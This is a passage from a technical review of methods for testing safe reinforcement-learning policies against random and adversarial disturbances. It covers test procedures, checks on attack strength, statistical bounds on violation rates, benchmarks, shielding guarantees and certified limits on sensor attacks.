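| Ganguly and colleagues | Velocities and angles | Not stated | No random arm | Trained alongside the policy | No |
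| Liu and colleagues | Sensor readings | Maximum error | Yes | Critics fitted to the tested policy | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Sensor readings | Maximum error | Yes | Estimate from 20 recorded episodes | Yes |

Only three of the ten studies compare random noise with an attack of the same maximum size. Of these, Pan and colleagues set no cost budget, and the other two disturbed sensor readings rather than the dynamics. None of the ten therefore measures how much more cost an attack on the dynamics causes than random noise of the same size. Bossens's second grid comes closest, but its moves fail at different rates in the two tests.

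### A test procedure

A tester can fill this gap for a particular policy in five steps. An *arm* is one noise condition of the experiment.

1. Freeze the policy, along with anything that will run beside it in use, such as a recovery controller. Retraining under noise would produce a different policy.
2. Measure how far the real system departs from the simulator, and choose several noise scales around that value.
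3. Run an arm without noise, then run fully random noise, partially random noise and a constraint-aware attack at every scale. The three noisy arms share one size limit.
4. Plot the average cost against the scale, with one curve per arm and a horizontal line at the budget. Record the reward and the share of episodes that end early too, since a policy can keep its budget by standing still or by crashing.
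5. Report the smallest scale at which each arm breaks the budget.

For the second step, the owner of a robot vacuum could log the commanded and actual wheel speeds during a few hours of cleaning. If the two nearly always differ by less than 4 centimetres per second, scales of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would cover normal use and leave some margin. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) instead adjusted the scales by hand until the controllers could no longer balance a simulated pole. This shows how much disturbance makes the controllers fail, but the tester still needs to know how much the real system encounters.

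Applying the same size limit to random and adversarial noise takes some care. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the tester has to clip it or use another distribution. Uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $0.58\varepsilon$, while noise that takes either extreme with equal probability has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. The choice of distribution can therefore determine whether a policy passes the random-noise test.

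Two attackers with the same numerical limit can also have different options. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) distinguishes attackers that can only change the probabilities of existing transitions from attackers that can add new ones. In its warehouse robot example, the first kind can make another robot block the way more often. The second can also remove a shelf, opening a path to a stairwell the robot could not reach before. The random and adversarial tests should allow the same kinds of changes, equally often.

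Glossop's results suggest using a fixed pattern over time for the partially random arm. Glossop tested four controllers on the pole task, with 25 runs per setting, and measured reward without checking constraints. A steady push that began two steps into the episode did much more harm than white noise, which changes independently at every step. The controllers could withstand stronger pushes that lasted only two steps. Two-step errors in the sensor readings had no effect even when they were very large, but repeating sawtooth errors made it hard for every controller to balance the pole. A simple partially random arm would pick a random direction at the start of each episode and keep it throughout.

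The delivery cart shows what the fifth step might report. Once its motion has settled, the cart breaks the earlier budget of one point per 100 steps at these push sizes:

| Arm | Smallest push that breaks the budget |
|---|---|
| No noise | Not applicable |
| Fully random, half the pushes towards the kerb | About 0.19 m |
| Partially random, three quarters towards the kerb | About 0.11 m |
| Attack, all towards the kerb | Just above 0.10 m |

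If the largest push measured on the real floor is 0.08 metres, the cart stays within its budget in every test arm. If it is 0.15 metres, the cart stays within its budget only when the pushes cancel out, so the engineer needs to check whether the pushes on the real floor do.

### Checking the strength of the attack

An attack that causes less cost than random noise of the same size is a failed attack, and its low cost is no evidence that the policy is safe. The proof is short. Let $\Delta$ be the set of perturbations allowed at each step. A *strategy* $\sigma$ is any rule for choosing from $\Delta$, and $J(\sigma)$ is the policy's expected cost under that rule. Drawing every perturbation at random is one such rule, which we can call $\rho$. A maximum over all the rules cannot be lower than the value for one of them, so

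$$J(\rho)\;\le\;\max_{\sigma}J(\sigma).$$

This holds even if the attacker doesn't use random numbers. The random arm's expected cost is an average over many possible noise sequences, so some sequence must have a cost at least as high as that average. The attacker could play that sequence every time. If three equally likely sequences have costs of 2, 3 and 10, random noise has an expected cost of 5, while an attacker that always plays the third sequence causes a cost of 10.

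The arm without noise provides a second check. Oakley and colleagues require every set of perturbed systems to include the original one, so the attacker may do nothing. The best attack must therefore cause at least as much cost as no noise. One of Liu and colleagues' attacks, the maximum action difference attack, failed both checks in Car-Run, where it caused far less cost than random noise and slightly less than no noise.

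These checks compare expected costs, so a small difference between two measured averages may be due to chance. They also apply only if the attacker could have produced the same random noise. For example, an attacker allowed to alter only one reading in ten can do less harm than noise on every reading, even if it is the best possible attacker under that limit.

Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. In the hopper experiment from the first section, one reward attack did more harm than random noise but far less than the strongest attack of the same size.

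If an attack fails, the random arm can help repair it. The tester saves every noise sequence, picks the ten with the highest cost and replays each in fresh episodes, because the highest of many measurements is often partly luck. The most harmful sequence in the replays gives the attacker a better starting point. In a small world with a table of transition probabilities, such as Bossens's grids, the tester can avoid sampling. Oakley and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the most harmful change to the table, and a model checker to compute the exact probability that the system still satisfies its safety rule. The search can still miss the worst change.

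### Four combinations of results

If a policy stays within its safety budget under both random noise and the attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attack was. The tester can check this by running the same attacker against a policy with a known weakness, such as one trained without a constraint. If the attacker can't break that policy, its failure to break a better one is little evidence of safety. The tester should also increase the noise scale until the policy fails, to find its breaking point.

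A policy that passes under random noise but fails under attack is harder to judge. The attack is arguably too coordinated to be realistic, since wind is not directed at the kerb and a long series of coin tosses would almost never favour that direction every time. Protecting a policy against attack can also greatly reduce its reward, as it did for some of Liu and colleagues' policies.

However, errors can line up without an attacker, as they did for the cart with the sloping floor and the worn steering. Rare failures also become frequent in a large fleet. If coin-toss noise puts a cart over the kerb on one step in 100,000, then 1,000 carts that each make 10,000 steps a day spend about 100 steps a day over the kerb. If someone might sabotage the system, the coordinated attack is the realistic case.

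The tester can clarify this disagreement by weakening the attack until the policy passes. Suppose the attacker chooses only some of the cart's pushes and coin tosses decide the rest. At 0.12 metres, the cart exceeds its budget of one point per 100 steps once the attacker controls about 40% of the pushes, so that about 70% of all pushes go towards the kerb. Because this modest bias is enough to make the cart fail, the result matters much more for ordinary use than it would if the cart failed only when the attacker controlled every push.

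When a policy fails under both kinds of noise, even uncoordinated noise does too much harm. The tester should first look at the arm without noise, because the policy may have been over budget from the start. If random noise does nearly as much harm as the attack, the policy may operate too close to its limit, and a slower or more cautious policy might fix the problem. The noise may also be too strong for any policy to withstand, as it could be in Bossens's test with the arrows.

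The remaining combination is a policy that fails under random noise but passes under attack. This cannot happen with the best possible attack under the same size limit. The policy has still failed, and the attack needs fixing. Its search may be poor, but the tester should also check whether the two tests used different size limits, whether the attack had an objective other than cost, and whether there were too few episodes.

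### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy goes over budget in a share $p$ of episodes. The chance that $n$ independent episodes all stay within budget is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Episodes, none over budget | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
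| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$. The earlier figure of 0.04% for 10,000 episodes is slightly higher, probably because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the upper bound.

Queeney and Benosman used ten episodes at each setting. Even if all ten were clean, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about one episode in four. Each bound covers only one arm at one scale. To be 95% confident in 20 such bounds at once, the tester can replace 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula, which raises the bound for 50 clean episodes from 5.8% to 11%.

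The violation rate and the expected cost need separate treatment. Suppose 50 episodes all have a cost of zero, the budget is 5 and the highest possible cost of an episode is 200. Up to 5.8% of episodes could still have a positive cost, so the expected cost could be as high as

$$0.058\times200=11.6,$$

more than twice the budget. It takes 119 episodes without any cost to bring this bound below 5. A tighter bound is possible if the tester knows that single episodes cannot be so harmful.

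These bounds also apply to an attack, but only the one the tester ran. If a fixed attacker causes no violation in 10,000 episodes, that attacker rarely succeeds, but another might succeed every time.

Running more episodes of one policy measures the effect of chance events in its environment, but not how much policies differ when the same algorithm trains them from different random seeds. Suppose an algorithm produces 20 policies, of which 19 never break the budget and one always does. With 50 episodes per policy, there are 50 violations in 1,000 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent would give a violation rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But the experiment contains only 20 policies, and finding one that always breaks the budget is compatible with a true share of such policies anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

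If each of $m$ policies runs for $n$ episodes, the variance of the average cost is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{policies}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episodes}}^2}{mn},$$

where the two variances describe differences between policies and between episodes of the same policy. More episodes shrink only the second term. An engineer with one finished policy can therefore spend the whole computing budget on episodes, whereas a researcher who compares algorithms needs more training runs. For an algorithm, three safe training runs out of three leave an upper bound of 63% on the share of unsafe policies, and 20 out of 20 leave 14%.

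The arms are easier to compare if the tester runs every policy in all of them. The tester can then take the difference between each policy's results under attack and under random noise, and average those differences. This removes any variation between policies that affects both arms equally.

### Robust Gymnasium and its safe tasks

Robust Gymnasium provides much of the software for such a test. It can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment, and it accepts any algorithm as the adversary. Nine of its tasks have safety constraints, such as a speed limit or a requirement not to fall.

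Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a disturbance. *In-training* disruption is present during both training and testing. *Post-training* disruption is present only during testing, so it suits testing a frozen policy. In their experiments on HalfCheetah, PPO's reward fell quickly as Gaussian noise on states or actions increased, particularly when the noise appeared only after training. However, they use the labels inconsistently. In a supplementary experiment on rewards, the policies labelled as under post-training attack had been trained with noise and tested without it.

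The experiments on safe tasks apply disruptions only during training. Gu and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with two constrained algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to its actions or to the cost it observed. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly, but PCRPO performed better with noise than without it. In another experiment, noise of 0.3 on the walker's observations lowered the reward of both algorithms.

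These disturbances are random and don't depend on the constraint, although Gu and colleagues call them attacks. The experiments used three training runs, and the costs appear only in graphs. Noise on the observed cost also tests learning more than it tests the finished policy. A frozen policy chooses its actions from the state and normally doesn't take the cost as input, so the same noise after training would not change its behaviour.

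The benchmark does compare random noise with an attack, but on reward. The attacker is a large language model that receives the current state and reward and returns a false state. On a simulated four-legged robot, it reduced PPO's reward more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. That noise averages 0.5, so if it is added to the readings, it shifts them systematically as well as varying them randomly. The language model's noise was supposed to stay in the same range, but in the published example code, the limit appears only in its instructions, and the program passes the model's output on without checking it. Part of the attack's advantage could therefore come from larger errors.

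A proper safety test could use the same tools to train the walker without noise, freeze its policy, and record its cost under clipped random noise and under an adversary that maximises cost within the same limit.

### Guarantees from shielding

A test samples some episodes or attacks, while a guarantee covers every case within its assumptions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a *shield*, a program that blocks choices by the policy that could make the risk of breaking a safety rule too high.

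They first try every action in every state many times in a simulator, or in a simplified version that keeps only what matters for safety. From the counts, they calculate an interval for each transition probability, using the same kind of bound as for clean episodes. If a transition never occurred in 50 tries, its probability could still be as high as about 6%. But all the intervals in a model must be correct together, so each must be wider. With 1,000 transitions and 95% overall confidence, the probability of that transition could be as high as 19%.

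The intervals define an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ for each state and action. The shield then needs the lowest risk that a policy can achieve from each state under the worst transitions in the set:

$$\beta(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rule is already broken,}\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_a\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\beta(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

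At the start of an episode, the policy has a risk allowance, such as a 5% chance of ever falling down the stairs. At each step, it divides the allowance among the possible next states, giving each at least its own $\beta$. The shield permits a choice only if the worst-case average of the new allowances does not exceed the current one.

Suppose a vacuum near the stairs has an allowance of 5%. Driving forward has up to a 20% chance of leading to a spot where the risk of falling is at least 30%, and is otherwise safe. The worst-case risk is $0.2\times0.3=6\%$, so the shield does not permit the vacuum to drive forward every time. It can permit a policy that drives forward 80% of the time and otherwise turns away safely, because the worst-case risk is then $0.8\times6\%=4.8\%$.

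Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys the shield satisfies the safety rule with the required probability, provided the true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. The guarantee holds during and after training. Under further conditions, they also prove that for any policy that is safe throughout the uncertainty set, the shield permits some policy that earns almost as much reward.

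The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 95% confidence in the learned intervals. The robust shields kept the observed safety rate above the required level. With small or moderate samples, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell below that level, although the policies earned good rewards. With too little data, the robust method sometimes couldn't produce a shield, because the uncertainty set was so large that no policy could meet the requirement.

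Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, repeated over three random seeds. Fifteen episodes without a violation still leave an upper bound of 18% on the violation rate, so the main support for the method is the proof. The proof requires samples from the dynamics that the policy will face, as Bossens's uncertainty sets do. Because data cannot rule out a transition that never occurred, the method must also assume either that the possible transitions are known or that none has a probability below a stated minimum. The guarantee limits the probability of breaking a rule, not the expected cost that the earlier experiments measured.

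### Certified limits on sensor attacks

A *certificate* gives a perturbation size below which no attack can cause a safety failure, and a successful attack gives a size at which one can. If a policy has a certificate for errors up to 0.01 and some attack succeeds with errors of 0.03, the smallest error that can cause a failure lies between those values. With attacks alone, the lower limit is unknown.

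Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify simulated driving policies that see the road as an image. One neural network estimates the positions of nearby cars, and another uses these positions to choose an action. For a given maximum change to the image, their method works as follows:

1. It calculates how far the estimated positions could be wrong.
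2. It finds every action that the policy might choose given those errors.
3. It simulates each action and repeats the calculation from the next state, which produces a tree of possible futures.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it certifies this size and tries a larger one.

An unsafe state is a collision or a distance of less than one unit from another car. The tree covers every action that an attacker could cause, and possibly some that no attacker could. The certificate can therefore understate how safe the policy is, but it can't overstate it if the calculations in the first two steps are correct.

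The number of possible futures grows quickly, but most of them need no simulation because small errors rarely change the action. The method explored less than 5% of the full tree for a horizon of 5 steps and less than 0.01% for 10 steps.

Policies without adversarial training drove well, but neither they nor policies with a standard form of it received a meaningful certificate. Wu and colleagues got the best balance of reward and certified safety by training the whole policy to resist image changes and the first network to estimate the cars' positions correctly despite them. The other policies' true thresholds may have been higher than the method could certify, so this result does not prove that those policies were unsafe. Finding out would require an attack.

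The certificates cover at most 15 steps from a known starting state and require a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They cover only errors in the image, not changes to the dynamics.
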